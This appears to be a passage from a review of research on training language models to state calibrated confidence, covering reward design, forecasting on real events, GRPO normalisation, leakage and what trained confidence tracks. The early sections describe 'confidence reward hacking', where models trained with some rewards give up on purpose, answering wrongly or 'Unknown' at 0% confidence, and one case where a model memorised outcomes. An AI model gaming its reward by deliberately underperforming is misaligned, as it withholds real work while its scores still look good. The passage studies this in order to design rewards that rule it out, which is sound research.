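The expected reward is therefore p − kp(1 − p). If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, this is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 when k is 1, and 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 when k is 2. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% always earns 0, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly when k is 1, but by answering wrongly on purpose when k is 2.

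Trying has a higher expected reward than giving up when the model's chance of success, p, is above 1 − 1/k. With k = 1, any chance of success is enough. With k = 2, the model should give up on every question where its chance is below 50%. Its calibration scores would still be excellent, because it would report 0% confidence on those questions and get them wrong.

The log score is riskier than the Brier score because its penalty has no upper limit. When the log score has a weight of 1, a real attempt earns more reward than a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence only if the model's chance of being right is above about 65%. A smaller weight lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities. It could then predict the next draw or answer "−1"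 with 0% confidence. Trained with the log version of the reward, the model answered "−1" almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. With the Brier version, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log version caused no collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed this way

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. It has to meet two conditions:

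- Honest confidence must earn the most, whatever the chance of being right.
- At confidence close to zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

The second condition may look too weak, since it concerns only one end of the scale. But let V(p) be the expected reward of an honest model with probability p of being right:

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)]

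The bracketed term is zero because the expected reward is highest at c = p, so its derivative with respect to c is zero there. This leaves V′(p) = f(p) − g(p), so the expected reward rises with the chance of being right whenever right answers receive a higher reward than wrong ones at the same confidence. The first condition also implies that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence and only needs to be checked there.

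For the weighted Brier reward, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so the second condition holds only if k is at most 1. RLCR sets k to 1, the largest value that meets this condition.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. In their modified version of HotpotQA, easy questions come with both relevant paragraphs, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

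| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Brier, k = 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Log, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as would be expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Reward hacking that affects only some questions could be hard to notice because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

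The theory predicts the incentive to give up, but not whether a model will learn to do so. On BigMath, k = 2 did no visible damage, even on hard problems. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed with k = 2 at every level of difficulty, including on easy problems that the correctness-trained model got right 53% of the time. The expected reward may explain why such a collapse persists. With k = 2 it is 2p² − p, which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25 and doesn't return to 0 until p = 0.5, so a model that has given up would at first earn less if it started trying again.

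A log reward can also be safe in practice if its weight is small. With a weight of about 0.19, hacking would increase the reward only at confidence levels below 0.5%, which the model could not express in these experiments. Accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-trained model.

### From abstention thresholds to confidence rewards

Kalai and colleagues' scoring for abstention, with its penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer at threshold t, leads to the same family of rewards. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives every threshold equal weight. If threshold t has a weight w(t) instead, and the model counts as answering at every threshold below its stated confidence c, the total rewards for right and wrong answers are

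f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t / (1 − t) dt

Weighting each confidence threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. These are the rewards RLCR uses, so RLCR amounts to an abstention test that counts low thresholds more than high ones.

Tan and colleagues prove that all rewards built this way are safe from confidence reward hacking. An honest model answers only at thresholds below its chance of being right, where its expected score is positive, and gets 0 at the others. Giving up would earn 0 at every threshold, so it can't do better than honesty. They also prove that, conversely, every safe reward is a weighted total of this kind, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

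Jiayun Wu and colleagues had already trained models with rewards of this type, using behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning. Using many thresholds matters because a single one carries little information. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This teaches the model to recognize whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but gives it no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%. When they told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 for the model trained for correctness.

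### Rewards that lean towards caution or confidence

All proper rewards favour the true probability, but they differ in how much they penalise a model for missing it. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by the same amount, 0.04. Under the BAS reward, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by only 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its own accuracy does better by erring on the low side. Tan and colleagues also construct rewards that penalise underconfidence more, including one under which stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.018 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.024.

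The trained models mostly followed this order, showing more overconfidence under rewards that penalize it less. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. A developer who considers confident errors especially harmful could therefore choose a reward that favors caution. This choice would matter less as the model got better at estimating its own accuracy.

This caution may reduce accuracy, however. On hard DeepMath problems, accuracy was 29.2% with the BAS reward, compared with 41.9% for the correctness reward and 39.8% for RLCR. On easy ones, the figures were 33.1%, 53.1% and 51.1%. One possible reason is that the BAS reward's penalty for confident errors is so large that it dominates early training, when the model is still overconfident. Confidence reward hacking can't explain the gap, because a model never gains by giving up under the BAS reward.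 On the other datasets, the BAS reward did little harm to accuracy.

### Where accuracy suffers

In theory, RLCR should not reduce accuracy, since a model gets the most reward by giving its best answer and stating the true chance that the answer is right. In practice, the measured drop in accuracy varies widely. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics and averaged their results over six tests, including competition problems. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8B Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

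Part of the explanation may be that RLCR gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions. With k = 1, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p². Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy on hard questions was lower with RLCR than with the correctness reward on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. A smaller k would make the incentive to improve accuracy more even across easy and hard questions and would still favour honest confidence, but it would weaken the incentive to be calibrated.

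Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, propose a different explanation. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, making them more likely also raises the model's average confidence. An overconfident model needs lower confidence to be better calibrated, so improving accuracy and improving calibration pull its parameters in opposite directions. But the paper's formula for reducing calibration error treats accuracy as fixed. Making right answers more likely raises accuracy at least as fast as it raises average confidence, so the gap between them need not grow. The conflict therefore seems less general than the paper suggests.

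Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. DCPO also changes the target for the confidence, combining the correctness of each response with the accuracy of the group of responses to the same question. The correctness of a single response is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success. The group's accuracy, which is 62.5% if five of eight responses are right, is less noisy, but it is the same for all eight responses and so can't teach the model which of them are wrong.

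On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 11.8%, about as much as the correctness reward did, and its final accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. It also lowered the model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Tan and colleagues point out a theoretical weakness in DCPO. It rewards a small absolute difference between the confidence and its target, which is not a proper score, so reporting honest confidence does not always earn the highest reward.

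It is also uncertain how much the separation itself contributes. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier penalty only to the analysis and confidence, calibration was worse than with RLCR and accuracy was the same. But they started from a model already trained for correctness, whereas DCPO trains correctness and calibration together. Ma and colleagues' benchmarks also included harder problems, on which RLCR could lose more accuracy.

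### Scoring confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, short for reinforcement learning with auxiliary reasoning confidence, keeps the RLCR reward and also asks the model how confident it is that its reasoning is correct. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any difference between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for confidence in the reasoning. No one checks the reasoning itself during training. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics problems to compare RL-ARC with RLCR and behaviourally calibrated training.

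| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Behaviourally calibrated | 54.8% | 0.23 | 47.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
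| Qwen3-8B | Behaviourally calibrated | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that Qwen2.5 had lost with RLCR and more than half of what Llama had lost, and its ECE was lower throughout. But in the other domains, Llama was more accurate before any of this training (46.0%) than after training with any of the three rewards.

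Using both extra penalties also means the reward is no longer proper. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%. A pull towards lower confidence would reduce ECE in unfamiliar domains, where models tend to be overconfident, even if the second number gave the model no new information about its reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because either penalty alone leaves honest confidence optimal, yet the penalty for wrong answers alone gave Qwen2.5 an ECE of 0.15 in other domains, slightly better than the two together. The penalty for right answers did more for accuracy, which was 47.5% with that penalty alone.

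### Several answers with probabilities

All of these methods produce one answer and one confidence, which discards useful information when several answers are plausible, as in a medical diagnosis from a few symptoms. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a probability for each. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. Each penalty therefore has a weight of 1/3, well below the limit of 1, so the model gains nothing by listing answers it knows are wrong.

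The researchers compared this model with one trained by ordinary RLCR, which they sampled three times per question. In the table, "first answer" means the top answer in this model's list, or a single answer from the ordinary RLCR model.

| Task | Training | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy, first answer | ECE, first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
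| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

Models trained to give three answers produced more right answers on every task. Generating the answers together also took fewer tokens than sampling three times (510 instead of 1,378 on the medical questions), because the model reasons only once. Prompting the ordinary model for a list did not have the same effect, and its lists contained only 0.49 right answers on average on the medical questions.

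However, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 12 percentage points on the medical questions, which matters if a user will act on only one diagnosis. On HotpotQA, the first answer's calibration became much worse. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The reward would have favoured lower totals, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and this model did not produce lower totals often enough to learn them.

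## Training on the outcomes of real events

Calibration rewards need questions with answers that a program can check. Questions about the future eventually get such answers on their own. A model can state the probability that a parliament will pass a bill by June, and in July a developer can score the forecast and train the model on the result.

### How forecasting differs from answering questions

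The outcome of a real event depends partly on chance, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, which is fixed and which a good enough model can give with certainty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, gives the example of rolling a die. The best forecast for a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69, while a forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. The 1/6 forecast scores better on average over many rolls.

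Most real events happen only once. Nobody can rerun an election a hundred times to check a 70% forecast, so a model can learn calibration only from many different events. When a model samples several probabilities for the same event, training scores them all against the same outcome. If the event happens, the highest forecast gets the most reward, whether or not the evidence justified it.

The outcome also arrives late, often by months. To avoid the wait, developers use events that happened after the model's training text ends but before they began their work. They then have to keep later information away from the model.

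### From news articles to training questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built an automated pipeline of this kind to train a model called OpenForecaster:

1. A language model reads a dated news article and writes up to three questions about it, each with some background, a resolution date and a short answer. One asks whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025.
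2. Another language model discards questions that the article does not clearly settle, keeps the best one and rewrites any wording that reveals the answer.
3. A search system adds up to five excerpts from other articles, all published at least a month before the resolution date.
4. The model in training writes eight responses to the question, each with reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer is right.
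5. A language model compares each answer with the known outcome, and the developers use the resulting rewards to update the model with GRPO.

About 248,000 articles yielded 745,000 candidate questions, of which 52,183 remained after filtering. Before the rewriting, more than 40% of the questions selected in step 2 contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for such clues. Training improved forecasting once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

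The pipeline in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) first generates yes-or-no questions from news published before a cutoff date. A separate model with access to later sources then looks up what happened. This order should avoid a bias in questions written from a known outcome. The Ukrainian question, for example, presupposes that parliament will confirm someone.

### Four training experiments

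Two other projects used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Its traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gave its model news headlines along with each question. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that does its own research.

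| Work | Model | Training questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | Brier score |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 generated, about 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Correctness plus calibration reward |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Log score |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 from Polymarket, at 3,965 question dates | Brier score |

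The next table gives results on later questions for three of these projects. Scores can be compared only within the same test. On yes-or-no questions, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Many questions in Forecast-Dojo, the test Ye and colleagues used, have several options. Its Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Test | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
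|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 1,265 questions | Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Metaculus, 293 questions | Original Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Generated, 500 questions | Original Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 |
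| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Forecast-Dojo, 230 events | Original GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | – |
| | After training | 0.626 | – |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | – |

After training, the 14B model forecast better than o1, a much larger model, but much worse than the market price. Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question, buying when the forecast was above the price and selling when it was below. The trained model's bets made $52 and o1's made $39, so the forecasts seem to have contained some information that the prices lacked. The model trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

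In *Future-as-Label*, Qwen3-32B started out barely better than always predicting 50%. Much of its improvement could have come from recalibration. Its initial ECE of 0.218 means that miscalibration added at least 0.218², or about 0.047, to its Brier score. Perfect recalibration would therefore have produced at least two-thirds of the 0.068 improvement on Metaculus. The experiment did not include a recalibrated version of the original model, so it does not show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

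OpenForecaster's reward differs from the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used, because it counts correctness twice. With y for correctness and q for stated confidence, as before, it is

R = 2y − (q − y)²

With the extra correctness term, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p², compared with p² under the ordinary version. At p = 0.1, that is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so an answer that is unlikely to be right is much more worth attempting. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time under the ordinary version, but only about 4% of the time with the extra term. Its accuracy also improved, and its calibration score did not worsen.

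On 302 questions from news outlets not used in training, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, namely SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). Calibration rewards on ordinary questions also improved calibration in other domains, so this result does not show that forecasting questions are especially good for teaching calibration.

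Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's long-term forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the probability of two events both happening should not exceed the probability of either one. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but its detailed results show only 15% and 4%. The model did clearly worse on one check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Measured violations of this rule rose by 37% to 46%.

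AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues trained, searches an archive of dated news, reads articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. In training, it forecasts each event on several dates, and each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. This gave a Brier score of 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo, better than the 0.668 from training on one date per event. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. It may partly come from variety, since the version with several dates trained on almost four times as many different situations.

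The researchers also tested how much of the improvement came from finding better articles and how much came from forecasting better with the same articles. They saved the articles that the original model and AlphaBet had each found, then asked both models to forecast from each set. The original model scored 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with AlphaBet's. AlphaBet scored 0.642 with the original model's articles and 0.628 with its own. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating probabilities better from the same articles.

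Using OpenForecaster's method on GLM-4.5-Air worsened its Forecast-Dojo score to 0.765. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenForecaster because its method produces one answer with a probability, so the evaluation had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

All four projects trained on past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment for training on a live stream of questions as they resolve. This removes the need to keep known outcomes from the model, but training must again wait for each outcome.

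### Why dividing rewards can push forecasts to extremes

Most of these experiments are based on an algorithm called GRPO. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. All four projects ended up using a method without this division, because dividing can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule.

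Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, half of the model's sampled forecasts are 70%, and the other half are 90%. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 90% forecast, minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
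| The same, divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly makes the 90% forecast less likely. The division makes a small gain count as much as a large loss, so training favours the higher forecast, which scores better 70% of the time. The same would happen if the model then compared 90% with 99%.

Ye and colleagues derived the target probabilities for this version of training. In large groups, the target for each outcome k is proportional to q_k / σ_k, where q_k is the outcome's true probability and σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. This ignores a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the two values are 0.7 / 0.04 = 17.5 and 0.3 / 0.16 = 1.875, so the target for the more likely outcome is 17.5 / 19.375, or about 90%. Once the model's forecasts are split between 90% and 99%, the target rises to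 about 98%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability between outcomes.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had identified the problem for yes-or-no outcomes. They first simulated 20 types of event with known probabilities. With the division, the trained model forecast 99%, the highest value available, for every type with a true probability above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every type below. Its ECE was 0.239, versus 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely differed (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

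The effect also appears with real events. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Removing the division also made some responses mix English with Chinese or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the log score, its Brier score was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, which was worse than before training.

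### Outcomes, market prices or human forecasts

A developer could avoid the noise in single outcomes by training the model to match a market price. Suppose an event's true probability is 30% and the price is off by five percentage points. The price's squared error is 0.0025. A single outcome of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it would take the average of 84 runs of the event to match the price's accuracy.

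Levy tested the effect of this noise on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model received a reward based on the true answer. For another, Levy treated the true answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 0 or 100 accordingly. The first model got about 75% of the answers right, and the second about 65% on average over several runs. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers got about 67.5%, so training on the random outcomes seemed to reduce accuracy overall.

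Levy concluded that prices make better training targets than outcomes. But in a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledged that the experiments had used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the results for outcomes. In the mathematics test, this division would have pushed answers towards 0 or 100, away from the correct range. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from noise and how much came from the algorithm.

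Training on prices did work. Levy used 512 Polymarket questions and measured the log penalty relative to the market's probabilities. Training reduced this penalty from 1.66 to 0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the small model learned to predict prices, which is not quite the same as predicting events.

Prices have other limitations. They exist only for questions that people trade on, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat the market's mistakes. Traders may also know things that are missing from the prompt, which leaves the model no way to work out the target. Still, matching the market would have been a large improvement for the 14B model, whose Brier score was 0.190 compared with the market's 0.151.

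Forecasts from individuals or groups have similar advantages and drawbacks. AutoCast++, a 2024 system that Ye and colleagues discuss, learned from dated human forecasts, which show how opinion changed as news arrived. Another 2024 approach used outcomes to select reasoning, fine-tuning a model on its own explanations when they had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Of these targets, only outcomes do not inherit human errors, but training on them requires many more questions.

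### Leakage of future information

A forecast of a past event is a fair test only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, distinguishes leaks in the material given to the model from outcomes in its pretraining data.

Leaks in the material can be hard to spot. News sites update old articles, and a search engine may rank pages higher because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of news sites. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June and finds one from January that asks whether a minister will resign by December. That question could have resolved by June only if the minister had resigned, so a model could learn to answer "yes" to all such questions.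 Turtel and colleagues limited their test to questions originally scheduled to close before the data collection date.

When a model has no official cutoff date, as with Qwen3, its pretraining text may include the outcomes of test events. Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after Qwen3's release in April 2025. The tests in *Future-as-Label* begin in February 2025, so the training text could have included some outcomes, though the original model's poor scores suggest that it remembered few of them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, does not accept tests on past events as proof that a system matches the best human forecasters, partly because many of these studies report problems with leakage.

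### How many resolved questions it takes

Even a fair test needs many events to detect miscalibration. Suppose a model says 70% for events that happen 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 170 resolved questions with that forecast. If the events happen 65% of the time, the tester needs about 680. Miscalibration on rare events is even harder to detect, and it takes about a thousand forecasts of 1% to distinguish them from a true rate of 2%.

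The published tests are small by this standard. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,265 questions, 0.04 on 500 and 0.06 on 300 by chance alone. The market's ECE of 0.043 on Polymarket and the trained Qwen3-32B's 0.060 on generated questions are therefore not far from what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score. The 95% confidence interval for the ECE of Turtel and colleagues' trained model runs from 0.041 to 0.082. Questions about the same election or war also tend to have correlated outcomes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

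### Comparison with human forecasters

Live benchmarks avoid leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench draws some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

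Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments that become less reliable every month. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for market questions. By 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on this part of the benchmark by copying the market.

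Tournaments in which people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time provide better evidence. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score relative to the professionals was −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In another Metaculus contest, open to the public, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in August 2026 (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

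The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as top human forecasters on the questions in these contests. How much of this accuracy comes from training on outcomes is unknown, because entrants can also use search tools, combine several models and add other information. Mantic, whose bot came fifth in the public contest in August, has published a method for training on outcomes with GRPO, but this does not show how much the method contributed to the bot's result.

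Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are also harder to train on, because if the condition never occurs, the forecast has no outcome to score.

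## What trained confidence tracks and how far it transfers

RLCR and training on real events both improved calibration on subjects outside the training data. A model could achieve this by learning to detect its own errors, but it could also reduce its calibration error using simpler signals, such as how often it gets a topic wrong or how much its answers vary between attempts. Neither signal would reveal a wrong answer that the model repeats every time on a topic where it usually does well, and users are probably least likely to notice that kind of error.

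### An early test for shortcuts

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested whether models rely on a question's topic when judging whether an answer is right. They fine-tuned six versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B on about 20,000 graded answers to make this judgment. The training data contained almost no social science, but the confidence estimates were about as good on social science questions as on other subjects. Training on multiple-choice questions also helped with open-ended ones, and transfer in the other direction was even easier.

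The researchers tested what the models had learned by replacing each answer in the training data with an incorrect one while keeping the original grade. Because the grades no longer depended on the answers shown, a model trained on this data could learn only which questions tend to be answered incorrectly. It still did surprisingly well, though significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers, which suggests that the models relied on both the question and the answer.

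Much of what the models learned was not specific to themselves. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found something similar in models that take images as well as text. Training a model on its own past accuracy taught it how good it was overall, but taught it no more about which kinds of task it would do badly on than training on another model's results would have.

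### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether trained confidence follows accuracy or answer consistency. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering and without written reasoning. The researchers read the predictions from the model's internal activity, using a linear probe trained together with the model, rather than from a number the model wrote out.

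A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its answer consistency depends on how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour. With M options and probabilities p_i, it is

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

This is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Asked to choose from four cities, it gives Sydney 97% and the other three, including Canberra, 1% each. The entropy H of this distribution is about 0.17, so the model's consistency, 1 − H/ln 4, is 0.88. Asked for the capital of France, it gives Paris 97% and three other cities 1% each, so its consistency is again 0.88. A confidence signal based on consistency is therefore the same for both questions, although the model's accuracy is 0.01 on the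 first and 0.97 on the second.

Such a signal can still be well calibrated. If the model answers 100 questions this consistently and gets 90 right, stating 90% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, even though its ten false beliefs get the same confidence as its 90 true ones. To give the Sydney answer lower confidence, the model would need some other clue, such as having learned that it often gets similar questions wrong.

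The researchers kept whole topics out of training to test how well the predictions transferred. Across all models and datasets, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on these topics was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. Part of this difference may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number.

On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions that it almost always got wrong. It never reported confidence below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

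What confidence tracks varies with how similar a question is to the training data, and arithmetic is not special in itself. The arithmetic questions kept out of training were very similar to the training questions, whereas philosophy and ophthalmology were new topics. On science and medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

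The models learned to track consistency early in training and only later learned their accuracy on particular training questions. In science and medicine, this later learning did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare it to an outside observer learning from examples which topics a model is good at.

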